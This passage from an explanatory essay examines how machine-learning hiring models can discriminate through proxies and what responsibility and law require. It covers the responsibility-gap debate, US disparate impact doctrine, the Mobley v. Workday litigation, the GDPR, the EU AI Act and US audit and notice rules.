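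His second warning fits pymetrics closely. The last applications in the data date from December 2022, but the independent analysis didn't come out until 2026. By then, the applicants had long since found other jobs or stopped looking.

Neither warning requires the machine to want anything, so Samuel could be right that machines have no will and Wiener right that they are dangerous. Amazon's new recruiting engine had no likes or dislikes, although Dastin's story opens with the discovery that it "did not like women". It scored résumés by their words, and some of the words that lowered the score were more common on women's résumés. When the team feared that it would discriminate in other ways, they weren't expecting it to do so on purpose. Another round of training might have given weight to other words that were more common on men's résumés.

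A hiring model can follow a rule nobody programmed without acting independently. The pymetrics models gave the same applicant the same score every time, which made the simulation possible. Training a model on different employees produces a different rule, and the model stops rejecting people when someone switches it off.

### Is anyone responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a moral problem with learning machines in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they knew enough about what it would do and could control it. When a machine changes its own rules by learning, neither its makers nor its operators can still predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

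The argument is strongest for machines that go on learning while people use them. Many hiring models, however, stop learning before they score anyone and change only when someone retrains them. An employer can test such a model on thousands of old applications before using it to reject anyone, and can learn a good deal about how it behaves even if nobody could predict that by reading it.

Critics of Matthias also point out that people still choose the records, the target and the tests, and decide to let the score determine who is rejected. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that if a responsibility gap appears, it will be because people chose to arrange things that way. Kirsten Martin, in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2019), argues that a company that sells an algorithm too obscure for its users to question takes on more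 responsibility for the results. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil raised a cruder worry in *New creepy model* (2013), a post on her blog mathbabe. She expected employers to train their own biases into a model and then say, "The machine told me to do it."

The browser pattern leaves little or no responsibility gap, because Evolv's researchers noticed it and, by Housman's account, the clients left it out of their decisions. Amazon's case is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because the team couldn't guarantee what the next version of the tool would learn. But the team didn't need that guarantee to be responsible for the tool, since it could check the results and end the project, and it did both.

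Responsibility is harder to assign in the pymetrics case. Each employer chose the 50 or more employees, but probably did not know how their play in the balloon-popping game would affect Black applicants. The vendor restricted the training and reported reassuring averages. No employer could see that an applicant had failed everywhere else. The vendor could, since it had records from all of them, but nothing in the study suggests that counting such people was anyone's job. This gap in responsibility has more to do with how the companies divided the work than with machines that learn.

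Matthias still has a point about the individual applicant. Even if the vendor was careful and the employer asked sensible questions, she may have lost the interview because of a proxy nobody could have guessed. It would be harsh to blame anyone for that rejection. But people knew by 2014 that proxies were likely to turn up, so anyone who didn't look for them chose not to. Someone can also owe her a second look without having done anything wrong, and whether the law requires one is a separate question.

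Bana advises employers to determine which applicants their algorithm screens out for each position. Ideally, they would regularly let a random group of applicants past it and see how those people do.

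## What the law asks for when the reasons are unknown

The rejected warehouse applicant may have a legal claim even if nobody can tell her why she scored badly. Much of discrimination law concerns how a hiring method affects groups of applicants, which an outsider can measure without understanding the method. Other laws entitle her to an explanation or to the data behind her score, and some only require the employer to test the model and tell applicants that it exists. A programmer who can't explain her random forest could still comply with several of these laws.

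### Shutting out a group without meaning to

American law separates *disparate treatment*, treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*. An employer causes disparate impact when a neutral-looking requirement excludes one group more than others and the job doesn't justify it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The power company required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for all but its lowest-paid departments. These requirements kept out a disproportionate number of Black workers. The company lost, regardless of whether it had meant to discriminate, because it couldn't show that either requirement was related to doing the jobs well.

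People who challenge hiring models mostly rely on disparate impact, because it is hard to prove that anyone intended a result that surprised the model's own builders. Scherer and colleagues set out the three steps that courts have followed since *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* in 1975:

1. The applicant shows that the test selects people in a racial pattern significantly different from that of the applicants.
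2. The employer shows that the test is related to the job.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer's purposes without a similar effect.

To take the first step, her lawyer needs the scores, the results and each applicant's group. The pymetrics researchers did this calculation for hundreds of positions without explaining any of the models. It is less clear how big the difference between groups has to be. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Scherer and colleagues complain that the Guidelines hedge the rule "to the point of meaninglessness". A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if few people applied.

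The variety of possible models may help the applicant at the third step. Many forests fit the same personnel records about equally well, so one might select more women without being less accurate. Her lawyer would only have to show that such a forest exists, without having to understand it or the employer's forest. But the lawyer would need the employer's records to train it.

### When the only justification is a correlation

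Lawyers disagree most about the second step. If a psychologist wrote the test, the employer can ask her to explain in court why each question matters. The warehouse employer can only show that people with higher scores stayed longer.

A programmer who can't explain her model may still be able to validate it under the Guidelines. They accept a statistical study that links scores to an important job outcome, if the link is significant at the 5 percent level. An employer may use some outcomes, including length of service, without a full analysis of the job if it can show that the outcome matters to the business. To guard against results that come from luck, the Guidelines suggest large samples or cross-validation, both of which are routine in machine learning.

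For a big employer, the 5 percent level is a very low bar. The smallest correlation that passes it is roughly

r = 1.96 / √n

where n is the number of hires in the study. With 100 hires, that is about 0.20. With 5,000 hires, it is 0.028, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The people who drafted the Guidelines saw this problem coming. A low correlation from a large study is subject to "close review" if the test has a large adverse impact.

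Barocas and Selbst argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that a model trained to predict a legitimate job outcome would probably survive the second step because it does predict that outcome. They regard this as a weakness in the law. Pauline Kim makes a related objection in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017). If "job related" requires only a correlation, a model built from correlations passes almost by definition. She would require the employer to show that the model is both statistically valid and substantively meaningful, which includes dealing with biased or unrepresentative data.

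Scherer and colleagues think significance tests have little practical value when the samples are huge, and would replace them with a flexible test of whether it is reasonable to rely on the correlation. They would also require the employer to analyse the job, identify its essential functions and build the model around those.

In the invented warehouse, care work became a proxy for sex because a late-shift supervisor had driven many women out. Among the warehouse's 1,000 past hires, the correlation between care work and leaving early is 0.09, which is above the 0.062 threshold for statistical significance. The employer could therefore present its model as job-related, even though the correlation exists only because of the supervisor.

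Under the Guidelines, employers should look for bias in the outcome itself when groups differ on it, so a court should catch this problem if somebody raises it. Under Kim's approach, the employer would have to address it from the start. Under Scherer and colleagues' approach, the employer would have to say which warehouse duty suffers when a person has worked in a care home.

Kim's test suits opaque models best, though Barocas and Selbst may well be right about how courts would decide. Most of the test concerns the records, the target and who is missing from the data, and the programmer can answer questions about those without reading the trees. A strict job analysis would be much harder for her. She could show that retention matters to the warehouse and that the questionnaire covers sensible traits, but not that the forest's combinations of 42 answers have anything to do with moving boxes.

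An employer that retrains its model to even out the results might face a different lawsuit, for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for the vacancies. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well. Scherer and colleagues want courts to accept some techniques for evening out a model's results, but employers can't yet count on that.

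### Fewer federal cases

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints of job discrimination, then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September.

A president's order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, that applicants can still sue for themselves. But they have lost an investigator with the legal power to demand documents, which matters a lot when the evidence is on a vendor's servers.

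At least one state, Connecticut, has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. An employer there can't escape liability by saying it doesn't know how its hiring model works.

### Proof from records instead of reasons

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) claims that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. The paper accepts that nobody can find out what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but argues that courts have never had good access to people's reasons either. A recruiter may lie about why she rejected someone, or may not know herself.

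A lawyer can investigate a learned model without anyone having to explain an individual score. She can ask which outcome the programmer chose, which records the model was trained on and which features it received. She can also change one fact about an applicant and run the model again. In the warehouse case, her expert could add each person's sex to the 1,000 records, notice that the women who left early came mostly from one shift, and train a second model without that shift. If care work then stops counting against people, the problem came from the supervisor.

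Kleinberg and colleagues also think hiding race from a model can be a mistake. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. A college's model can learn that those students get better grades in college than their letters suggest, and correct for it, but only if its data include race, which discrimination law often discourages.

The main claim by Kleinberg and colleagues holds only if companies store the training data and every component of the algorithm, and make them available for examination and experiments. They warn that without these safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software suggests that they were right to insist on these safeguards.

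### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and didn't get any of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. Some employers also gave him personality tests, which he says were likely to reveal his anxiety and depression. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

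Workday argued in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that discrimination law didn't cover a software vendor. Judge Lin (2024) disagreed. She reasoned that employers can't escape liability by handing their hiring to another company, and that this company can be liable as the employer's agent. She has since ruled on several versions of the complaint.

| Claim | Judge Lin's ruling |
|---|---|
| Workday acts as an agent of employers | Let it go ahead, July 2024 |
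| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed it, July 2024 |
| Workday discriminated on purpose | Dismissed it, July 2024 |
| The tools have a disparate impact by race, age and disability | Let it go ahead, July 2024 |
| Workday broke California law from its headquarters there | Let it go ahead, June 2026 |
| The tools use signs of illness as proxies for disability | Let it go ahead, June 2026 |
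| The tools have a disparate impact on Asian Americans | Dismissed it, June 2026 |
| Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the tools on its own applicants | Struck it out, June 2026 |

A claim can go ahead if it could be true and the law would recognise it. The claim about Asian Americans failed because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates.

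The proxy claim comes from Jill Hughes, one of the later plaintiffs, who according to HR Dive has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin had thrown out an earlier version. The new one alleges that hiring tools can detect medical leave, or patterns that look like treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, a Reuters story, gives gaps in employment history as an example. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin allowed these allegations because they fell within the changes she had permitted Hughes to make. She did not find that Workday's tools screen people out because of such gaps.

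Someone with access to the tools could check by inserting a one-year gap into each of a few thousand résumés and scoring them again. If the scores fell, Hughes would have strong evidence, even if no engineer could explain how the model had learned to give lower scores to résumés with gaps.

Workday calls the claims false. It told Reuters that its tools don't make hiring decisions, but the complaint quotes the company's website as saying that the software can save time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates. Workday also told Reuters that the tools look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That doesn't really answer Hughes, because a model can disadvantage a group that it has no data on. Workday also says it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

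### Getting hold of the evidence

The plaintiffs asked for the results of those tests, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that the test data counted as confidential legal advice because Workday's attorneys had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand. When the plaintiffs had subpoenaed the customers, some told them to ask Workday.

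The judge ordered Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools. But the Duane Morris lawyers conclude that companies should have attorneys direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. If companies follow that advice, outsiders will often lack the records that Kleinberg and colleagues consider essential.

Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an analysis that Workday commissioned from an outside firm, Secretariat. The analysis covers people who applied to Workday itself, so it can't show how the tool treats applicants at other employers that set it up differently.

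Even without those records, the plaintiffs' expert found that rejections of Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations above what chance would produce, and those of women more than 15, according to the podcast. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent everyone in their position. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they argued individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complicated to be realistic.

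Those numbers make luck an absurd explanation for the gap, but they don't measure its size. Suppose a tool advances 20 percent of a million White applicants and 18.2 percent of 200,000 Black applicants. That difference is about 18 standard deviations, yet the ratio of the two rates is 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule. The actual gap could be smaller or much larger. The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections came quickly and at night or on weekends, which suggests that no person read the applications.

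Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's reply of November 10. Workday says that the three features in dispute came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says that applicants described the same rejections and silences both from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a reasonable point against the applicants' own accounts, but it doesn't compare rejection rates.

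The plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse the age claim because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include anyone's age. More than 15,000 people had joined that claim by October 7, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Workday has asked Lin to break up this group as well, and she will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Her decision may depend on whether one answer can cover all the employers. It would be even harder to argue that a single answer applies to every employer in a case against a vendor that trains a separate model on each client's turnover, as in the Mexican study. The three firms' forests in that study ranked the same applicants so differently that proof of bias in one would be weak evidence of bias in the others.

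The public record doesn't show that Workday's tools are of that kind. The 2024 complaint alleged biased training data and said that the software incorporated pymetrics, whose models learn from current staff. According to the podcast, the plaintiffs now say that the features rely on "historical hiring data", which could simply mean whom recruiters chose. According to Workday's documentation, the skills feature measures how similar an application's skills are to the job's. Workday (2026) describes Spotlight as checking résumés against a job's qualifications and grading them from A to D. Since August, customers have been able to use a language model to do the checking and write an explanation. Workday says that a separate product does use performance and time in role, but that product suggests internal moves to current employees and doesn't screen outside applicants.

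### The right to an explanation

European data protection law gives individuals more legal options. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if the consequences are serious, and the regulation's introduction mentions online recruiting without human involvement as an example. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then she can usually demand that a human reconsider the decision. The programmer doesn't have to explain the model for this review to take place, although a reviewer who knows only the score has little basis for judging the decision.

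Article 22 can still apply when a recruiter is the one who clicks "reject". In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. A hiring score that recruiters almost always follow might be treated the same way.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested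 that the company might meet this requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

This ruling is fairly good news for the warehouse programmer. Listing the 4,000 yes/no questions behind an applicant's score would fail as an explanation because nobody could follow them. But the court's suggestion comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, such as telling the applicant that a 4 on question 17 would have earned an interview. Using a simplified stand-in model to explain the score would be riskier, since the court asked about the procedure that was actually applied. The ruling doesn't require the programmer to know why question 17 matters, so a lawful explanation could make no sense to her or the applicant.

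Companies often answer that such details are trade secrets. The court ruled that in a dispute, companies must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its duties for such software were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. Vendors will have to:

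- examine their training data for possible bias;
- document the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it optimises for;
- keep logs and test its accuracy;
- give employers enough information to interpret the scores and use them properly.

The programmer could do most of this. She knows the records, the target and the settings, and she can tell the employer what a score means and how far off past estimates have been. Employers will also need people who can oversee the system and overrule it, and they don't have to be able to trace how the forest produces a score either. The Act also gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the part the system played and the "main elements of the decision". An employer might honestly answer that the score fell below the cut-off, and add a counterfactual or two. Courts will have to decide whether that is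 enough.

In January 2026, two job applicants in the United States sued Eightfold, whose software scores candidates for large employers, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. That law covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. The applicants argue that Eightfold's profiles and scores are such reports, which would give them the right to know about the reports, see them and correct mistakes. Eightfold denies the claim.

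If the applicants win, a vendor could comply without being able to explain its model, because these duties mostly concern the accuracy of the information in the file. The Act lets reporting companies keep "risk scores or predictors" out of the file they disclose. An applicant might therefore discover that her file lists four months of warehouse experience instead of fourteen, and have it corrected, but never learn how much the mistake had hurt her chances.

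The lawsuit describes the score as a rating of how likely a candidate is to succeed, but that description doesn't show what the score was trained to predict. There is no public evidence that Eightfold trains it on how people performed or how long they stayed, and *Decision Traces* implies that it doesn't.

### Audits and notices

American states and cities have mostly asked for tests, records and announcements. The table covers the rules that matter most for hiring scores.

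| Rule | What it requires | Could the programmer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | A yearly independent bias audit, a public summary and advance notice to applicants | Yes. The auditor compares results by sex and race |
| California civil rights rules, since October 2025 | No unlawful discrimination through automated systems, and four years of records | Yes, if she tests the results and keeps the data |
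| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Notice, a chance to opt out in some cases and information about the system's logic on request | Probably, with counterfactuals and a plain description |
| Illinois, since January 2026 | Notice, no discriminatory effects and no postcodes as stand-ins for protected groups | Yes, but leaving out postcodes doesn't remove other proxies |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | The main reasons for a rejection, a chance to correct data and an appeal | Only partly. She can't honestly give reasons she doesn't have |

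Colorado's law comes closest to requiring the reasons for a decision, which the programmer doesn't have. She could report estimates of how much each trait affected an applicant's score, but a rejected applicant could easily misread them. Employers should check the current text, because legislators revisited the law in 2025 and postponed its start from February to June 2026.

California's four-year rule gives applicants part of what Kleinberg and colleagues asked for. But stored data help applicants only if they can get them, and Workday's test results, though presumably stored, were privileged. The state's civil rights rules do give employers a reason to disclose their tests voluntarily, since evidence of good testing can help them defend against a claim.

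New York City's audit is the easiest duty to meet. An auditor calculates the selection rates and impact ratios for each sex and racial group, and the employer publishes them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although anyone who sues could use the result as evidence. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, two of the grounds in the Workday case. The notice must tell applicants which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and a list such as "emotional control, rule adherence, safety at work" would probably be enough.

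Few employers seem to do even this much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has rarely looked for violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one apparent problem, but the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17.

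A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If the warehouse employer concludes that its managers make the real decisions, it can skip the audit without telling anyone. An applicant who finds nothing on its website can't tell whether the employer has no scoring model or considers its model exempt.
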